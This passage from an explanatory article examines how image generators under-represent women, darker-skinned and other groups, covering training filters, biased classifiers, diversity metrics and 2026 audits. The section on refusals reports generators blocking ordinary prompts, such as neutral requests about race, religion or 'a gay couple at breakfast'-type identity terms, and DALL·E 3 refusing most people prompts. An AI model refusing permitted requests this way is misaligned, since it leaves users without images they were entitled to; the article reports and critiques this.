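Reweighting also cannot bring back a picture that the filter has deleted. If a filter removed every photograph of women swimming, giving extra weight to photographs of women at desks would not teach the model to draw women swimming. Women could then appear as often as before but with less variety, and OpenAI's word counts would not detect this within-group sameness.

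### The press calls it erasure, and DALL·E 3 loosens the filters

The press covered this side effect when only about 400 people had access to DALL·E 2. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that OpenAI's researchers wanted to filter out sexual content because it could do disproportionate harm to women, and that the filtering had left fewer images of women in general. Vox called the result "another kind of harm to women: erasure".

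The word fits the CEO pictures, from which women nearly vanished, better than it fits a 14% drop in captions. Still, Vox had identified the basic problem that a measure against harmful portrayal can itself cause absence. This can happen unintentionally when the people the measure should protect appear more often in the pictures it removes, so a filter against demeaning images will tend to remove the most images of the groups most often demeaned online. The filtered copy of GLIDE passed the check for explicit content, and OpenAI noticed the missing women only because it also compared the filtered and unfiltered copies on an ordinary prompt.

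For its next generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company said it did this to have more training data and to reduce the model's bias against generating women.

The people in early users' images then tended to be white, young and female. This fits the idea that loosening the filters increased the number of women, but OpenAI did not report a test that separated the filters' effect from that of the other changes to the model. The model could also produce too many women across all prompts and still produce too few for "a ceo".

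The early version of DALL·E 3 also sometimes turned harmless prompts, such as a request for "an individual" having a picnic in a park, into suggestive pictures. OpenAI saw this for both sexes, but it was especially noticeable with women. The company addressed it after training by adding a classifier that checks each finished picture. If the picture looks too sexual, the system runs the prompt again while steering away from such images. This reduced the rate of suggestive pictures to 0.7% on prompts designed to provoke them.

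Controlling the output seems better for representation, since the model can still learn from ordinary pictures of women that a strict training filter would have discarded. But it also relies on a classifier, which may be skewed in the same way.

### Whose pictures the filters remove

There is good evidence that some classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three programs that detect "not safe for work" images. The test used about 22,700 photographs from two collections in which annotators had recorded each person's perceived gender. All the photographs were harmless, so every flag was a mistake. In one collection, the most skewed program flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. In the other, the rates were 5.1% and 0.8%.

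Most of the women in the wrongly flagged pictures were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. When Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image drove the program's decision, they often found it was a woman's face. This was true even in one picture where a man wearing much less was beside her.

The audit makes OpenAI's second explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it tested other classifiers. The collection with the largest gap may also contain more borderline pictures, because its makers used looser rules when gathering it from the web. The size of the gap also varies a lot between programs. The safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which blacks out images it flags, misclassified 5.5% of the pictures of women and 4.1% of the pictures of men in that collection, and showed almost no gap in the other.

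Filters that don't target sexual content can also remove some groups more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a quality filter for DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. The filter uses OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image, and keeps the top 30%. It was more likely to discard material associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some groups that were already scarce lost a larger share than common ones did, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". The makers of the LAION collections used the same kind of filter, so the mix of people that Girrbach and colleagues counted in LAION-400M may reflect filtering as well as the web itself.

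Developers can also try to remove sexual content from a finished model, which is called machine unlearning. Wei et al. (2024), in *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, found that some of these methods increased existing biases by up to six times. They traced the increase to skewed artificial training data used in the process and could reduce it by choosing a better mix. Like OpenAI's reweighting, this result suggests that developers can avoid much of the damage if they look for it.

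Recent evidence on training filters comes mostly from text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they described. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups scarcer in the data. A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined 72,659 sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. One filter, a list of sexual words, caught 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. It caught 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

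At least one filter had already flagged each of these sentences, so the percentages don't measure the risk for an ordinary sentence about a woman. Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

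### When the generator refuses

Image generators can also leave people out by blocking prompts. In March 2025, a user showed that ChatGPT's new image generator would draw "sexy men" but rejected "sexy women" as against its policy. NDTV (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a bug and promised to fix it. The evidence was a single screenshot, but the pattern resembles that of the DALL·E 2 filter, which also restricted images of women more than images of men. Such rules can also block non-sexual requests. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) discusses generators that blocked prompts about menstruation and childbirth.

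Larger tests show that some generators often refuse prompts about identity. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests. The rate was 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. The refused prompts included neutral ones such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which failed on all three attempts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3% of requests, so a generator can evidently handle these prompts with few refusals.

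Refusals also distort the measurement of bias. *IMPLICIT-Bench* notes that Nano Banana 2's average bias score is based on a different set of prompts from the other models' scores. Auditors should therefore report the refusal rate for each group next to the bias score.

DALL·E 3's filters blocked requests for pictures of people far more often than requests for pictures of food. In *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well generators depict less familiar cultures, DALL·E 3 produced pictures for 97.6% of the food prompts but only 33.5% of the prompts in the category "People". Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced pictures for 98.8% of the "People" prompts. These figures don't show whether DALL·E 3's filters blocked people from some cultures more than others.

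*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compares refusal rates across regions. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan and 52% for Ukraine, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 refused none. Almost all of DALL·E 3's skew was in politics, so it probably reflects caution about political subjects more than limits on who may appear in an everyday scene.

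*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) compares refusals across identities most directly, but the comparison is difficult to interpret. It asked two image generators to edit 1,002 artificial faces to "look" Hispanic, Black, White or Asian and also gay or straight. An OpenAI model refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on which collection the faces came from, even after five tries. It refused "gay" more often than "straight", and Asian and Hispanic more often than Black or White. A Google model refused almost none of the requests.

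In this case refusing may be the right response, because there is no way to make a face look gay without a stereotype. When the models complied, Datta and colleagues could train a classifier to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy. The uneven refusals are still a concern, because if the word "gay" alone makes a refusal more likely, someone who asks for a gay couple at breakfast may get nothing. The experiment didn't test such requests.

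### A comparison from text: animals without a gender

Writers can avoid bias by leaving gender out, an option rarely open to someone drawing a person. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a University of Washington study, suggests that this can also coincide with near-erasure. It tested six language models by having them continue a story about a talking animal. Each prompt began with one of seven animals, none with a stated gender, announcing "I must go to the" river, farm, kitchen or store. The team also varied the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. They collected 23,800 stories and used software to find which pronouns referred to the animal.

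The animal was "it" or "they" or had no pronoun in 57.2% of the stories. It was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2% (513 stories). For comparison, the team used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
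| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but this compares the models' stories from all four settings with a survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% male, which makes female animals a little under five times less likely than in the survey. The models wrote more neutral animals than people did, with about a fifth fewer male animals and about four-fifths fewer female ones.

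The paper argues that relying on neutral language can make gender bias worse. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (August 2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, said the team hypothesised that developers use neutrality to avoid bias. Researchers can only test most of these models from outside.

The differences between the models make that explanation less convincing. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. If neutral wording reduced the share of females, more neutral models should generally have had lower shares. The more likely cause is that the models strongly favor males whenever they do choose a gender. Checking only how often the models avoid gender would miss this, so the advice to count the genders as well is sound even if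 the explanation is wrong.

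## Imagen 3 and GPT-4o: measuring sameness as bias

In 2022, OpenAI looked at pictures for prompts such as "a ceo" and counted words in captions, and discovered that its filter had made women scarcer. Google later measured directly how narrow the output was for its generator Imagen 3, publishing the figures in 2024, and OpenAI published similar figures for GPT-4o's built-in image generator in March 2025. Both companies reported these tests separately from their tests for hateful, violent or sexual pictures, so on paper, at least, they accept that sameness can be a fault even when the pictures demean nobody. Both generators now have successors, but their scores still show what a measure of variety can miss.

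### The homogeneous-output rate

In its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024), Google says it wanted varied output "within the requirements of a user prompt", particularly in how people look. To test this, it ran generic prompts that ask for people and used classifiers to sort the pictures by three perceived attributes. The categories were broad:

- Gender was masculine or feminine.
- Age was 0–30 or over 30.
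- Skin tone was one of four bands on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The bands were 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10.

Google calls a prompt's output homogeneous for an attribute if every image generated for the prompt falls into the same category. The homogeneous-output rate is the share of prompts for which this happens, and a lower rate is better.

| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
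|---|---|---|
| Masculine : feminine, all images | 67.3 : 32.7 | 62.5 : 37.5 |
| Skin tone 1–3 : 4–6 : 7–8 : 9–10, all images | 69.2 : 21.9 : 8.1 : 0.8 | 63.6 : 18.1 : 16.7 : 1.6 |
| Aged 0–30 : over 30, all images | 55.6 : 44.4 | 58.2 : 41.8 |
| Homogeneous-output rate, gender | 50.00% | 15.48% |
| Homogeneous-output rate, skin tone | 25.89% | 19.66% |
| Homogeneous-output rate, age | 36.16% | 25.94% |

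From Imagen 2 to Imagen 3, the share of prompts that produced people of only one gender fell by more than two-thirds, while the overall gender ratio changed by less than five percentage points. Imagen 3's people were slightly further from an even split across age categories than Imagen 2's, but fewer prompts produced people of only one age category.

This is possible because the overall ratio pools the pictures from all the prompts. Suppose two generators each draw ten pictures for each of ten occupations:

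| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five jobs such as "engineer" | 10 men, 0 women | 6 men, 4 women |
| Each of five jobs such as "nurse" | 0 men, 10 women | 6 men, 4 women |
| Overall men : women | 50 : 50 | 60 : 40 |
| Homogeneous-output rate | 100% | 0% |

Generator A produces equal numbers of men and women overall, but it never shows a woman as an engineer or a man as a nurse. Generator B shows both men and women in every job, although its overall ratio is less balanced.

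A's perfect balance also depends on which jobs the auditor picked. If the list had seven jobs like "engineer" and three like "nurse", A's ratio would be 70:30 without any change to the generator, but its homogeneous-output rate would still be 100%. Google says it counted prompts because it wanted the output to reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse, and it worried that a test with equal numbers of stereotypically masculine and feminine prompts would give a biased model a good score.

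### How much Imagen 3 changed

A prompt stops counting as homogeneous as soon as one picture differs from the rest, so the fall from 50.00% to 15.48% does not show how varied the pictures became. Women's share of all the pictures allows a rough estimate. It rose by 4.8 points, while about 34.5% of the prompts stopped being homogeneous for gender. If all of those prompts had previously shown only men, and nothing else changed, women would now appear in about 14% of their pictures (4.8 divided by 34.5). If some had previously shown only women, the men added to those prompts would partly offset the women added to the others, and the real change could be much larger. Google would have to publish the shares for each prompt to settle this.

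The rate also depends on how many pictures the tester generates for each prompt. If a fraction *p* of a generator's doctors are women, the chance that *n* pictures all show the same gender is

*pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

For a generator that draws women 10% of the time, this chance is 66% with four pictures, 12% with 20 and almost zero with 100. Google's description of the test doesn't give the number of pictures per prompt. The comparison between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 is still fair if Google tested both models the same way, but the 15.48% can't be compared with another company's figure.

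Google doesn't state the number of prompts in this test either, but the percentages indicate that it was 224. The three rates for Imagen 2 exactly match 112, 58 and 81 prompts out of that total. With about that many prompts, the improvement in gender is far too large to be due to chance. The improvement in skin tone amounts to about 14 prompts, so chance may explain part of it.

Broad categories completely hide the absence of some groups. The age measure puts people aged 31 and 80 in the same category, so a generator that never drew anyone over 40 could still get a perfect score. The gender measure has no category for non-binary people. None of the measures can detect sameness within a group.

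### The test with 140 professions

A separate team at Google, which kept its test data from the developers, asked each model for 100 pictures of people in each of 140 professions, or 14,000 pictures per model.

| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tone 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tone 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tone 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Women, where the classifier was confident of gender | 30% | 36% |
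| Women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| Men who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

Google concluded that Imagen 3 still tended towards lighter skin, men and younger-looking women, though less than Imagen 2 did.

The last three rows together show that the gap between men and women is much wider among people who looked 35 or older than it is overall. In Imagen 3's pictures, women of that age made up about 5% of the people whose gender was clear (14% of 36%), and men of that age made up about 26% (40% of 64%), a ratio of about five men to one woman. The ratio in Imagen 2's pictures was 14 to one, so Imagen 3 was a large improvement, but someone looking through its pictures of lawyers and engineers would still rarely see a woman in mid-career.

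The darkest skin tones appeared in only 0.3% of pictures, or about 42 if the classifiers labelled all 14,000. Even if each of those showed a different profession, roughly 100 of the 140 professions would have no one with very dark skin in any of their 100 pictures.

Google published only pooled figures for this test, and these have the weakness that the homogeneous-output rate was meant to fix. In principle, 36% women could come from 50 professions that showed only women and 90 that showed only men. The low homogeneous-output rate makes this unlikely, but that rate comes from the developers' own test, which they used to guide their work on the model. A team can improve the score it tracks more than the behaviour the score is meant to measure. The two tests gave similar results for the overall share of women, which rose by five points in one and six in the other. Google reported no similar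 check on the fall in the homogeneous-output rate to 15.48%.

The Imagen 3 paper also did not report what caused the improvement. Google removed near-duplicate images from the training data, used another model to write more varied captions, and reviewed how the data represented people. Any of these could have helped, as could changes unrelated to fairness, since Imagen 3 was a new and generally better model.

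### Entropy and varied outputs

OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the model behind ChatGPT. It is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones, whereas DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on under-specified prompts. Some asked for an individual, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and others for a group, such as three construction workers.

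OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and counted it as varied ("heterogeneous" in OpenAI's wording) for an attribute if the results included more than one category. The frequency of varied outputs is the share of prompts counted as varied. When both measures use the same categories and number of pictures, this frequency equals 100% minus the homogeneous-output rate.

The other measure, Shannon entropy, also takes account of how evenly the categories appear. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the category of the next person drawn. If every picture shows a man, there is no uncertainty and the entropy is 0. If men and women are equally likely, uncertainty is at its highest and the entropy is 1. For *k* categories with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

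entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …) / log *k*

A category with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The table below shows the formula's result for several splits between men and women, and the chance that 20 pictures include at least one man and one woman.

| Men : women | Entropy | Chance that 20 pictures include both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 1.00 | nearly 100% |
| 79 : 21 | 0.74 | 99% |
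| 90 : 10 | 0.47 | 88% |
| 95 : 5 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 99 : 1 | 0.08 | 18% |
| 100 : 0 | 0 | 0% |

Entropy falls slowly at first as outputs become less balanced, so a generator can be quite lopsided and still score 0.74. The frequency of varied outputs is an even looser measure. A generator that draws women only 5% of the time will count as varied on nearly two prompts out of three.

OpenAI's scores were as follows:

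| | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Gender: varied prompts | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Race: entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Race: varied prompts | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Skin tone: entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Skin tone: varied prompts | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

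GPT-4o did better on every measure. The high scores for groups are less impressive than they look, because a picture of three people gives three chances for someone different to appear. Twenty such pictures contain 60 people, and if each person had a 5% chance of being a woman, a set of twenty would include at least one woman about 95% of the time.

The shares behind these scores are more revealing:

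| | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
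| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DALL·E 3's figure of 86% men is compatible with OpenAI's 2023 account of early users' images, in which people tended to be white, young and female. The model had changed since that early version, and users ask for many things besides doctors.

### Why a 79:21 split scored only 0.27

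The table of splits gives an entropy of 0.74 for 79% men and 21% women, but OpenAI reported 0.27. Both figures can be right if OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. Generator A, with its all-male engineers and all-female nurses, would have an entropy of 1 if an auditor pooled its pictures and 0 if the auditor averaged the entropies of the two prompts.

OpenAI doesn't describe its calculation in detail, but the other figures also fit this explanation. Pooling the individuals GPT-4o generated gives an entropy of about 0.53 for race and 0.67 for skin tone, but OpenAI reported 0.36 and 0.50. If every prompt had produced a 79:21 split, about 99% of prompts would have shown both men and women, but only 46% did.

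So the 79:21 split describes hardly any individual prompt. In 54% of prompts, all 20 attempts showed the same gender, which gives an entropy of 0. Since the overall average was 0.27, the other 46% must have averaged about 0.59, the entropy of a split of roughly 86:14. A typical prompt in that group would have produced around 17 people of one gender and three of the other. The same calculation for DALL·E 3 gives roughly 90:10 for the 35% of prompts that varied. GPT-4o therefore varied gender on more prompts than DALL·E 3 and produced a more even split when it did, but the improvement is smaller than a reader might guess from OpenAI's description of "a broader range of results".

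The gap between the pooled entropy and the average, called mutual information, measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the gender of the person in the picture. For GPT-4o the gap is 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47, so knowing the prompt removes nearly two-thirds of that uncertainty. For DALL·E 3 the proportion is about 70%. For race in GPT-4o's pictures it is only about a third.

These proportions are approximate because they come from rounded figures and assume that every prompt counted equally. If OpenAI also used 20 pictures per prompt for the entropies, the proportions are slightly too high, because a small sample tends to look less varied than the distribution it comes from. The difference between gender and race is probably too large for these errors to explain. It suggests that a prompt's wording largely determined whether GPT-4o showed a man or a woman, while GPT-4o favored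 white people in most of the prompts.

A developer could reduce the bias toward white people by making other groups more likely to appear for every prompt. Doing the same for women would do less to reduce gender bias, because some prompts already produce only women.

### Groups that stay missing when output is varied

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o produced a variety of skin tones for 96% of prompts for individuals, but 0% of the people shown had very dark skin. For groups, the figures were 100% and 0%.

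These results are consistent because a prompt counts as varied if its pictures show any two categories, even nineteen people with light skin and one with medium skin. OpenAI rounded its shares, so 0% could mean anything under 0.5%, but even a group with a share of 0.5% would appear on average once in 200 pictures. At 20 pictures a prompt, it would be missing from at least 90% of the prompts. GPT-4o could therefore score almost perfectly for variety in skin tone while showing almost nobody at the dark end of the range.

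Southeast Asian people were also at 0% in all four columns, although more than 600 million people live in Southeast Asia. The classifier could easily have labelled Southeast Asian faces "East Asian" or "Latino", which may explain some of this. But East Asian people also became scarcer between DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, falling from 7% to 2% of individuals and from 13% to 4% in groups. Mislabelling can't easily explain why their share fell while the entropy for race, a measure of variety, almost tripled for individuals.

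Entropy behaves this way because it measures how even the shares are, regardless of which group has which share. A generator that drew 79% women instead of 79% men would get the same score. Leaving a group out completely doesn't lower the score very much either. A generator that drew six of the seven racial categories equally often but never the seventh would score 0.92 out of 1. With one of four skin tones missing, the score can still reach 0.79, so OpenAI could have raised GPT-4o's score for individuals from 0.50 to 0.79 without the model drawing anyone with very dark skin.

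The classifiers also labelled 19% of GPT-4o's individuals Black but put only 12% in the two darker skin categories combined. Even if everyone in those two categories was Black, more than a third of the Black people had light or medium skin. The boundary between "medium" and "dark" may explain some of this, and many Black people do have lighter skin. But a generator that adds Black people who are mostly lighter-skinned would score well on race while leaving out darker-skinned people.

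The developer could catch most of these cases by also publishing, for each group, the share of prompts in which nobody from that group appeared. For very dark skin, that share would have been at least 90%, shown next to the 96% for varied prompts. This would come closer to the standard that Dev and colleagues applied to female surgeons, who should keep appearing regardless of how many there are.

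### What the scores treat as ideal

OpenAI wrote that its data did not imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race, and that it expected a good model to have an entropy between 0 and 1. It also said that future work on gender would focus on raising the entropy and the frequency of varied outputs, which it called key metrics of progress.

Those two positions are hard to reconcile. Entropy is highest when all the categories are equally common, so trying to raise it means pushing towards equal shares. For gender, equal shares are close to the world's population. For race, each of seven categories would make up about 14% of the people, which matches no country. Equal shares would also depend on how the categories were defined, since splitting "white" into two would change what counts as equal.

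The homogeneous-output rate does not favour any particular mix, because a prompt passes once a second category appears in its images, but this also makes the test very easy to pass. Neither measure adequately describes a generator that leaves nobody out, though a generator that fails the homogeneous-output test on half of its prompts clearly has a problem.

OpenAI's eventual goal was for the results of under-specified prompts to suit the user's location, which would complicate the measurement further. If a user in Nigeria mostly got Black doctors and a user in Japan mostly got Japanese ones, the entropy for each user would be low, even though the generator was drawing many kinds of people overall. An auditor testing only from California would see only the distribution for California. The images could also leave out minorities within each country. For example, a user in Japan might never see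 a doctor who isn't Japanese.

Some prompts should not produce a high score. OpenAI separately tested requests that leave no room for variation, such as a picture of America's founding fathers. The people in GPT-4o's images matched the expected attributes 97% of the time.

### What later model documents report

The later documents cover harmful content but include little or nothing about who appears in the images. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), published two months after OpenAI's addendum, lists "representation" among the subjects that specialised teams tested but gives no results. A model card briefly summarises how a developer built and tested a model. This one is six pages long, so it had less room for detail than the technical report on Imagen 3.

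Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) does not mention tests of representation. It lists the kinds of content that Google's policies prohibit, including hate speech that dehumanises members of protected groups, and describes the testing in general terms. The *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) has the same list and mentions an automatic test of "style diversity", but this test concerns the look of non-photographic images, not the variety of people in them.

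OpenAI continued to publish detailed figures for harmful content. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports tests using prompts designed to produce pictures that break the company's rules. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules, and 0.9% got past the safety systems. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for each type of harmful content. On prompts designed to produce hateful images, the version called Sunburst made a safe picture 87.7% of the time. The safety systems blocked another 11.9%, and 0.36% would have reached the user, the same share as for Images 2.0. These tests measure negative portrayals, so they can't detect erasure.

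| Generator | Document published | Harmful content | Variety of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 2024 | Compared with Imagen 2, without rates | Shares and homogeneous-output rates |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | Rates by category | Shares, entropy and varied outputs |
| Imagen 4 | May 2025 | Compared with Imagen 3, without rates | Tests mentioned, no figures |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Prohibited content listed, no rates | No figures |
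| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | Prohibited content listed, no rates | No figures |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Overall rates | No figures |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Rates by category | No figures |

Google's later cards also omit rates for harmful content, so Google may have dropped the demographic figures simply because it moved to a shorter format. OpenAI, however, kept publishing safety figures, broken down by category, but left out the measures it had said would track its progress on gender. Readers of these later cards can't tell whether the share of prompts that produce both men and women has risen or fallen from GPT-4o's 46%.

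Companies may still run tests that they don't report. Google DeepMind says on its product page for Nano Banana 2, the public name of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, that it evaluates representation, but the model's card doesn't mention this. OpenAI may well run its 2025 tests on every new model without publishing the results. The documents don't give a reason for such omissions. A company might simply want to keep a card focused on new risks, or it might prefer not to publish numbers that one group of critics would call too low and another too high.

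The lack of published figures matters more as use grows. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its products. If only one in a hundred came from an under-specified prompt about a person, the model would determine who appeared in 40 million images a week.

Both companies have since published documents for newer generators. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists one for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image from June 2026 and one for Nano Banana 2.1 from October. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6, released in November, and describes it as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Those evaluations could include tests of who appears in images, as they did for GPT-4o, or only tests for harmful content, as they did for Images 2.5.

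## Image generators of 2026: who appears when the prompt names no group

The companies' recent documents don't cover who appears in the images, so most of the evidence about newer generators comes from outside researchers. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two widely used generators in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He ran each of four prompts ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic") 400 times on each generator. DeepFace, a program that guesses the age, gender and race of a face, labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 people white.

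### A "person" is almost always white

Each generator made 1,600 of the pictures:

| DeepFace's label | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 | 1,550 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 23 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 |
| Asian | 0 | 6 |
| Women | 1,499 | 470 |
| Men | 101 | 1,130 |
| Average age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

DeepFace also has a category for Indian people. The five racial categories in the table account for every picture, so it labelled nobody Indian.

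Gemini drew at least 86% women for every prompt. GPT Image 1.5 drew 99% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone", although most people would treat the two phrases as interchangeable. Across both generators, 61.5% of the pictures showed women, which looks more balanced than either generator was.

This audit found absence. The prompts gave the people nothing to do, so the pictures offer little evidence about stereotyped roles.

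### Who needs rescuing and who helps

*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven image generators scenes in which people have roles, such as an apartment fire or a fall on a subway platform. Each prompt asked for the reaction of a "nearby person", so a typical picture shows someone in danger and a bystander. The audit covered 4,200 pictures of emergencies and 1,050 of matching ordinary scenes. Three AI models labelled each picture, and the audit used the majority label.

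When the prompt named no group, men made up 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders. Older people made up 8% and 3%, and people with dark skin 5% and 6%. Emergencies seem to have increased the skew, since the gender split was on average 27 percentage points away from even in emergencies, compared with 15 in the ordinary scenes.

Other prompts specified the bystander's gender, age or skin tone, and Tang and colleagues counted how often that person helped:

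| Bystander | Share who helped |
|---|---|
| Men | 61.5% |
| Women | 55.6% |
| Young | 55.6% |
| Middle-aged | 61.6% |
| Older | 64.9% |
| Light skin | 62.8% |
| Medium skin | 62.3% |
| Dark skin | 66.9% |

Older and dark-skinned people rarely appeared by default, but when a prompt asked for them, they were shown helping at least as often as everyone else. On this measure, then, they weren't portrayed worse. With only a few hundred pictures per group, though, differences of four or five points could be due to chance.

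The pooled figures also combine generators that differed widely. In images from Seedream 5, made by China's ByteDance, one sex was shown helping about 2.6 times as often as the other, judging by the model's bias score. In GPT Image 1.5 the difference was about 8%. Tang and colleagues found both missing groups and stereotyped roles, but the evidence for missing groups is stronger.

### Twenty jobs and four versions of Stable Diffusion

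Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, checked whether generators improve from one version to the next. They had each of four versions of Stable Diffusion make 100 pictures for each of 20 jobs, using five prompt wordings per job. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people in the 8,000 pictures as men and 59.1% as white.

| Version | Men | White | Average distance from an even gender split, per job |
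|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 31.5 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 29.1 points |

The newest version drew the fewest men, so the paper's title is only partly right. But on average, the gender split within each job was about as lopsided as in the oldest version, because some jobs became more lopsided while others became less so. The share of men among pilots, for example, rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98%. The peak at version XL may be partly an artefact, since Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 × 512 pixels and XL was designed for 1024 × 1024.

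The target distribution was the American workforce. Women's share of the images was an average of 20 to 31 percentage points lower than their share of the workforce, depending on the version. Women are 48% of scientists in the workforce but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images.

Some of these results fit familiar stereotypes, such as the 97% to 100% of programmers drawn as men. But men also made up 57.6% of the people drawn in the ten jobs that Gupta and Brown class as historically female. Women are 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of those drawn by version XL. A stereotype about hair stylists would have produced more women, so erasure describes this result better. The audit therefore found both stereotyping and erasure.

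Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out in 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the newest products. Gupta and Brown also made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five jobs. Sixteen of the 20 programmers were men, as were all 20 construction workers. That may be an improvement for programmers, but 20 pictures are too few to measure it well.

### Kolors loses its women in Chinese

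Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested eight generators that anyone can download, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They collected 1,000 faces from each by prompting for a front-facing portrait of "a person", and 6,000 more by prompting for a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person. The FairFace classifier labelled all 56,000 faces.

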